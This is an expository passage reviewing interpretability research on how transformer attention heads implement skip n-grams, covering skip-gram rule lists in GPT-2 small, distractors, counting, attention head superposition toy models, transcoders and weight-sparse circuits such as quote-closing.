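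Describing some features takes many pairs. Feature 1476 of the same head is active in texts about cars, including one about a vehicle veering off a highway and another about Tesla owners. Its main keys are "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and the highest-scoring query for each is "sober". That word doesn't appear in any of the three published excerpts where the feature is most active. The resulting description is a long list of alternative pairs, and a match with any one of them should activate the feature.

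### How accurate are the lists?

To test a list, Friedman and colleagues predict that the output feature is active wherever a listed query feature is active and its key feature is active at the same position or earlier. They compare this with the model's real activations using three measures:

- precision, the share of predicted activations that are real;
- recall, the share of real activations that the list predicts;
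- F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They tested 100 randomly chosen features for each head, with lists ranging from about ten pairs to over a thousand. Longer lists gave a better approximation. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs but had lower precision. Features in higher layers generally had lower F1 scores and needed more pairs. They suggest that the input features may be a poor fit in those layers.

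According to the paper's abstract, around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. It sets no threshold for "well", and the results are plotted as average curves without printed values, so we can't check how many individual features are described well. The F1 axis for separate layers is marked only up to 0.8, so no layer's average comes close to a perfect score of 1.

A list that always predicts "active" is a useful baseline. Half of the test examples are positive, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 0.8 is only 0.13 above this baseline. If a list never predicts an activation, the team sets its precision to 1, which can make very short lists look more precise than they are.

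The choice of examples makes the test even easier. The positive examples are the texts where a feature is most active, and the negative ones are random texts where its activation is zero. (The paper gives 100 of each in the main text and 150 in the appendix, but both splits leave about 50 of each for the final test.) A random text will rarely contain a near miss, such as an "If" and a "then" that don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision.

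The effect could be large. Suppose a feature is active at one position in 1,000, and a list of rules catches every case but also matches 2% of the other positions. The list's precision would be 98% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In ordinary text, it would make about 20 false matches for every real one, so its precision would be about 5%.

The 64-token limit also favors the lists. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens. In a longer text, "If" is more likely to have appeared somewhere before a given "then", whether or not the two belong together, and many more tokens compete for the head's attention. The list accounts for neither problem, because it depends only on whether the source has occurred. The test also leaves out texts in which a feature is weakly active, where the pattern may be quite different.

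### When another word takes the attention

Because softmax makes sources compete for attention, a third word can stop a skip n-gram from applying even when its source and destination are both present. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, since the output feature depends on the third word being absent, and they call the third word's feature a distractor.

Feature 429 of head 0 in layer 0 is active at the end of web addresses and follows the pattern "[://] … [com]". It is active in "http://video.cnbc.com" but not in "http://twitter.com". The scores show why:

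| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score for "twitter" is barely negative, so most of the suppression must come from its effect on attention. Suppose all the features are active at a strength of 10 and no other tokens receive attention. The attention scores are then 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so "twitter" gets 86% of the attention. The output feature falls from 1.19 to 0.11. Nearly all of that drop comes from the attention "://" loses, and only about 0.06 comes from the negative value score.

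To count absence rules, the team took the main key k and query q for each output feature, then looked for another key with a higher attention score with q than k does and a negative value score. The paper gives three different proportions for the result. According to the abstract, over a fourth of features in the first layer have absence rules. In the introduction, a sentence about the first layer gives the share of skip-gram features with a distractor as "over a third", and in the results section it is "the majority".

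The appendix plots the share by layer, without giving numbers, and shows that distractors become more common in higher layers. The simplest reading is that "a fourth" refers to the first layer and "the majority" to all layers together, but that leaves "a third" unexplained. The counts also may not refer to the same pairs, because the definitions differ. The main text uses the key with the highest value score and then the best query for it, while the appendix uses the pair with the highest product of the two scores.

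None of these shares measures how often a distractor affects a prediction. With 24,576 features to search, a distractor can be easy to find. If three keys have higher attention scores with q than k does, and positive and negative value scores are equally common, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the three counts as a distractor. That distractor may never appear in the same text as k and q.

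The overlap is smaller in real texts. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. As the theory predicts, those examples had lower average activations than the ones with only the pattern, but texts that mention "twitter" may also differ in other ways.

Friedman and colleagues therefore also changed the texts. For features in the first layer, they found the token that most strongly activates each distractor and added copies of it to the start of texts that already contained the pattern. The paper describes adding one to four copies, but its plot covers zero to three. The average activation fell with each added copy but stayed at roughly 0.3 or above, so on average the distractor weakened the feature without switching it off.

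This is the study's strongest evidence for absence rules, because the rest of the text stayed the same. But the paper doesn't report a control with unrelated words. Any added token takes some attention and moves all the others to later positions, which could also lower the activation a little.

The lists of skip n-grams can't represent any of this. For "http://twitter.com", the rule "[://] … [com]" wrongly predicts an active feature. Random negative examples will rarely include such an address, so the error barely lowers the F1 scores. Selecting candidate pairs can't find distractors either, because it starts with the keys that have the highest value scores.

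### When the number of occurrences matters

A list of skip n-grams also treats one occurrence of a source the same as five. Friedman and colleagues found a feature of head 10 in layer 0 that depends on how often the word "games" has appeared. Its four most active published excerpts are:

| Excerpt | Times "games" appears | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a remark about who plays video games | 4 | 0.79 |
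| a comparison of bugs in old and new games | 3 | 0.63 |
| a headline about games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| a sports team's record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

This fits the earlier conjecture that a head can count a word's occurrences by dividing its attention between that word and the start token. If the start token gets three times as much attention as each "games", and all other tokens get almost none, the combined share for "games" rises from 25% with one occurrence to 40% with two, 50% with three and 57% with four.

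Four excerpts chosen for their high activations can't establish the exact relationship. The texts differ in length and subject, and the team did not add or remove copies of "games" as it did with the distractors. The study gives only a few examples of counting and doesn't estimate how common it is. Its accuracy test could easily miss counting because it only checks whether a feature is active at all.

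A head can also combine counting with suppression. In the paper's hypothetical example, Toronto and Vancouver make "English" more likely after "speak" and Montreal makes it less likely, so the result depends on which kind of city appears more often. A head could similarly balance parentheses by comparing the number of opening and closing ones. A list in which any single match is enough can't describe either case.

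The method also sets aside several complications. It assumes that one query feature and one key feature decide each attention score, but position might matter too, so that "If" loses its effect when it is far from "then". It also assumes that the key feature that attracts the attention is the one that strengthens the output. This fails for a head that always attends to the previous token and responds when that token is an adjective, because the attention depends on position rather than on the adjective. In later layers, the input features themselves depend on earlier heads and MLP layers, so a full description in tokens would need longer rules. And because the method handles one head at a time, it can't identify patterns spread over several heads.

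### Replacing heads with programs

A stricter test is to replace part of the model with the description and measure how much worse the predictions get. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They gave a language model a summary of a head's attention weights and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce those weights from the text alone. The resulting collection has fewer than 1,000 programs.

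On TinyStories, the median overlap between the programs' and the heads' attention was as high as 70%. Overlap here is the attention the two share divided by the total that either one covers. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with their best-fitting programs, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, and the models kept their performance on several question-answering tests.

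This result is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because each program has to work on new text without access to the head's attention there. But a Python program can express far more than a skip n-gram can. It could count words, match brackets or attend to the previous token. Reproducing where a head attends also covers only half of a skip-trigram, because the other half is the effect on the output. The 16% is most informative when compared with the damage from switching the same heads off, since removing some heads may barely affect the model.

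Friedman and colleagues scored how well their rules predict when certain features in GPT-2 small are active. They did not replace any part of the model with the rules, so the scores don't measure how much of its ability to predict text the model would keep if it used only the rules.

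## Is the single attention head the right unit to look for?

A single attention head is often the wrong unit for finding a skip n-gram, because a head can store many unrelated patterns, and some of them can depend on other heads too. For instance, head 1:4 in the small two-layer model helps complete "prevent … from", "keep … safe" and web addresses, so a single label for the head leaves out most of what it does. A pattern that needs two heads is harder to find because tests usually remove one head at a time.

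Researchers have tried splitting attention into smaller parts, blending heads, and training models that use fewer connections. In one sparsely trained model, researchers traced a skip n-gram for closing quotation marks to individual weights. Most of the other methods make attention easier to interpret but don't identify particular skip n-grams.

### How two heads can share three patterns

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan suggested that attention heads can store patterns in superposition. Superposition means a network stores more things than it has separate parts for, by letting them overlap.

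They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. The skip-trigrams shared a source but had a different output for each destination, as with "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". The note calls such patterns "OV-incoherent", and they produce the "keep … in → bay" bug when a single head stores them.

When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. In an invented example of how this can work, two heads have to store "keep … in → mind", "keep … at → bay" and "keep … to → yourself". Head A attends to "keep" from "in" and "to", and head B attends to it from "at" and "to". When head A attends to "keep", it adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to the logit of "yourself", and subtracts 3 from the logit of "bay". Head B does the same with "mind" and "bay" swapped.

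| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | mind | bay | yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| at | B | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| to | A and B | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The right word gains the most in every row. After "to", the two heads cancel each other's effects on "mind" and "bay". But neither head implements "keep … to → yourself" on its own. Without head A, "bay" would gain more than "yourself" after "keep it to", and without head B, "mind" would. The solution is imperfect, since "yourself" still gains 2 after "keep it in".

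### The algorithm behind the toy model

When the team published the note, they didn't know what algorithm their models had learned. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah then explained a simpler two-head model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. They found that two heads can store many of these skip-trigrams without errors.

Head 0 always attends to the current token and promotes the output that would be right if "keep" had occurred. From "in" it promotes "mind", and from "at" it promotes "bay". If "keep" has occurred, head 1 attends to it and has no effect on the output. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0's output.

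For example, let the current token have a score of 4 in both heads, let "keep" have a score of 8 in head 1, and let everything else have 0. With OV entries of 3 in head 0 and −3 in head 1, the logits change as follows:

| Text | Output | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | mind | +2.9 | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| keep it at | bay | +2.9 | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| turn it in | mind | +2.9 | −2.9 | 0 |

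Nothing promotes "bay" after "keep it in", so the bug is gone. This avoids the limit of one unrelated pairing per head for a given source, because that limit applies to what heads copy from "keep", and here they copy nothing from it. "Keep" affects the output only by drawing head 1's attention away from the current token. In a model with a direct path, one head might be enough, because the direct path could replace head 0.

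The usual methods for finding skip-trigrams would work poorly here. Neither head has an OV entry that leads from "keep" to "mind", so a search of the weights would miss the pattern. Setting head 1's output to zero would hardly change the prediction after "keep it in", so that test would attribute the pattern to head 0, which does not attend especially to "keep".

The trick relies on every skip-trigram having the same source. If the model also has to learn "break … in → half", and "break" draws head 1's attention away too, nothing cancels "mind" after "break it in". In the models the team trained, each head handled some of the skip-trigrams, instead of one head promoting outputs and the other cancelling them. Even so, the team wrote that it was no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description.

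### Counting pairs with reversed preferences

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, proposed a different reason for heads to share work. In their task, the destination token is always the same, but the correct output depends on two earlier tokens. Each text contains two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, some irrelevant tokens and a final 0. At the 0, the model must identify the pair of signal tokens, regardless of their order. There are ten possible pairs, including repeats such as 4 and 4.

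A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head attended to one signal token at a time, following a fixed order of preference, and the two orders were reversed:

- Head 0 preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

In a text with 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if the text had contained one, which rules out 2 with 3. It therefore promotes 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4. Likewise, head 1 attends to 4 and promotes 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. Only the correct pair, 3 with 4, gets a boost from both heads. When the two heads prioritize the numbers in exactly opposite orders, this process of elimination works for all ten pairs.

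A commenter objected that one head could do the job more simply by attending equally to both signal tokens, with each token promoting the pairs that contain it. For example, each token could add 2 points to every mixed pair that contains it and 3 points to its own double. In a text with 3 and 4, the pair 3 and 4 would then get 4 points, the doubles of 3 and 4 would get 3 each, and every other pair would get 2 or 0. This is just a sum of ordinary skip-trigrams. Greenspan and Wynroe had noted in the post that one head is enough if its vectors have at least four numbers.

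The same commenter thought the Anthropic team was wrong to treat a one-layer transformer as a set of skip-trigrams. If skip-trigrams aren't the model's natural units, having more of them than heads doesn't mean the model is overloaded. The commenter wrote, "You might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing!"

One of the post's authors largely agreed, saying that overlap and interference between heads aren't enough for true superposition. But the author also pointed out that two heads still solved the task when each head's vectors had only one number, which rules out the simple one-head solution. The author added that when the heads were wide enough for that solution, the two-head model still tended to use the reversed orders.

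I think the commenter is right about the name, because superposition strictly requires more independent things than there are dimensions to hold them, and neither toy task demonstrated that. Still, in both models, someone who studied one head by itself would misunderstand what the pair does. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

A later toy model fits the strict definition better. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly created five attention heads with random weights and trained a model to represent them with two. The five formed a geometry much like that found in earlier work on superposition, but mainly when the OV weights were sparse. The test did not involve skip-trigrams, because the inputs were random numbers and the attention patterns were supplied.

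### Giving each pattern its own head

If overlap is the problem, one solution is to replace an attention layer with a larger one that discourages sharing. *Gated Attention Blocks* tests this on a one-layer model with four heads, trained on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. A head counted as storing a skip-trigram if the model still ranked the right output first with any or all of the other heads switched off. Four skip-trigrams each met this criterion with a single head, but the fifth needed all four heads.

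The replacement layer had eight heads and learned to reproduce the original layer's output. Each head had gates that could block attention between particular positions, and training penalized the layer when several heads had open gates for the same pair of positions. After training, a different head implemented each of the five skip-trigrams.

This recovers skip-trigrams, but only in toy models where the researchers knew the patterns in advance. They also didn't compare the result properly with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads might account for part of the improvement.

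In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried something similar on a language model. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate one of the model's layers, and penalized heads with complicated QK and OV circuits. In theory, this penalty should split independent skip-trigrams into separate heads. Some of the new heads followed specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were messy, and the team did not list or count the patterns. They set the method aside because of training difficulties.

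### Blending heads in a language model

Anthropic has also reported a case in which several heads contribute to the same output and each head contributes to several outputs. Each head in the group promoted words such as "basket" and "NBA" in response to a basketball feature. The same heads promoted baseball words for a baseball feature and tennis words for a tennis feature.

To measure how common such sharing is, Jermyn and colleagues used what they call multitoken transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they also move information between positions:

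1. At each source position, an encoder turns the model's internal vector into a few active features.
2. Each feature has its own fixed blend of the layer's heads, such as 60% of one head's attention pattern and 40% of another's. This blend determines where the feature's activation goes.
3. At the destination, a decoder turns the features back into a vector that should match the layer's output.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

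The team treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because a single head is a special case of a blend, but a factor of two to four is large enough to suggest that heads are a poor match for the patterns. The result doesn't prove superposition in the strict sense, because blending would also help if several heads did nearly the same job, as induction heads often do.

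The transcoders also give some reason to doubt that skip-trigrams are a separate category. When the team grouped features by their blends of heads, the group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. If skip-trigrams were separate, one might expect many small groups for them and a few large ones for copying. This is because a head following "keep … in → mind" only has to pass on that "keep" has occurred, which takes a single number, while an induction head has to pass on which token it found, which takes many.

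Patterns may extend across layers too. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

Researchers still study single heads despite these results. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads in large language models.

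### Features for outputs and attention scores

A simpler method is to train sparse autoencoders on the output of a whole attention layer, which is the sum of its heads' outputs, so that no pattern has to be assigned to a particular head. Jermyn and colleagues found that the resulting features were broadly interpretable and included some for induction. But such a feature shows only where information arrives. A feature active at "in" after "keep" might well correspond to a skip n-gram, but we would need another method to trace it back to "keep". The heads that produce the feature can also vary from one text to the next.

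The other half of the problem is explaining why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention scores from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. About 1,000 induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstructed scores. Some of these features were more elaborate than token matching, including one for surnames and one for syllables that start with C or K. The method still had trouble reproducing the original attention patterns with a reasonable number of features, and the team reported no skip n-grams from it.

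Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic made more progress in 2025 by attributing attention scores to interactions between query and key features. But according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the resulting explanations usually involve many heads and don't reduce to simple attention circuits. Like the rules extracted from GPT-2 small, this kind of attribution can show which earlier feature attracted attention. Establishing a skip n-gram would also require showing that the same source, destination and output occur together across many texts.

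### The quote-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided much of this untangling by training models that had fewer connections from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

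One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. After

`print("hello`

the model should choose a double quotation mark, and after

`print('hello`

it should choose a single one. The tokenizer treats `("` and `('` as single tokens, so this is a choice between two bracket patterns, written `(" … → "` and `(' … → '`. OpenAI gives a plain account of the circuit in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and the paper adds the details:

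1. The embedding of the opening token records a single or double quotation mark in separate channels of the residual stream. (A channel is one of the numbers in the vector.)
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. The final token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores whatever comes between. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, which it copies to the final position.
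4. A positive value makes the double mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single mark more likely.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in a head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The circuit uses only one query-key channel and one value channel of the layer 10 head, so the unit here is smaller than a head. Both patterns use those same channels, and the circuit distinguishes them only by the sign of the value.

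Gao and colleagues mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, and the model still did the task almost perfectly. Removing the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. This is unusually direct evidence for a skip n-gram in a trained model, because it covers every step from the input token to the output.

The result is also narrow. The circuit selects which mark should close the string, but the task doesn't require it to determine when the string should end. The four central components have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are outside this circuit. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes have exactly one meaning on ordinary Python code, but others don't.

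A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, which a plain skip n-gram can't do. One head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal from the opening brackets. If each `[` contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to require `]]` instead of `]`.

If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets in a text of 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error.

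Across the 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. To study a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double-quoted string. They describe this result as preliminary.

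### Can we interpret individual weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and found the places where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python rule to describe those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. The rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second recovered at most 25%.

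The last column counts only rules that held up reliably on ten new sections of text.

| Model | Rule passes on the original text | Rule passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Weights in the sparse models were much easier to describe, though most still had no reliable rule. The study sampled only MLP weights, so it doesn't show whether single attention weights correspond to skip n-grams. Even the quote-closing circuit needed several weights working together.

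### Making attention sparse after training

Another way to simplify a model is to keep its weights dense but make it attend to fewer tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with models that others had trained. They added an on-off gate to every connection between two positions in a head. The query and key determine how likely a gate is to be open, and a closed gate sets the connection's attention weight to exactly zero. Further training reduced the number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target.

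| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The small increases in loss correspond to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. In a 64-token text, a head can attend along 2,080 connections, so 0.22% of them is about five. A GPT-2 head therefore attends to no tokens from most positions, which ordinary softmax attention doesn't allow.

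Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 continued a repeated sequence of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

These tasks don't test for skip n-grams. Repeating a sequence of letters requires induction, and the other tasks involve names, numbers and function arguments. The method makes attention sparser, which should make it easier to see which earlier word a prediction depends on, but nobody has used it to list skip n-grams. The extra training may also change how the model solves a task, so a circuit in the sparse version isn't necessarily the one the original model used.

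The example closest to a skip n-gram is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which calls for "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on "small", while the original model needed more than 40 heads for the same share. All five read from "large" and wrote at the end of the prompt. Features for both "opposite" and "large" helped attract their attention, which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for this kind of prompt. Even with sparse attention, then, the connection between the two words was spread across several heads.
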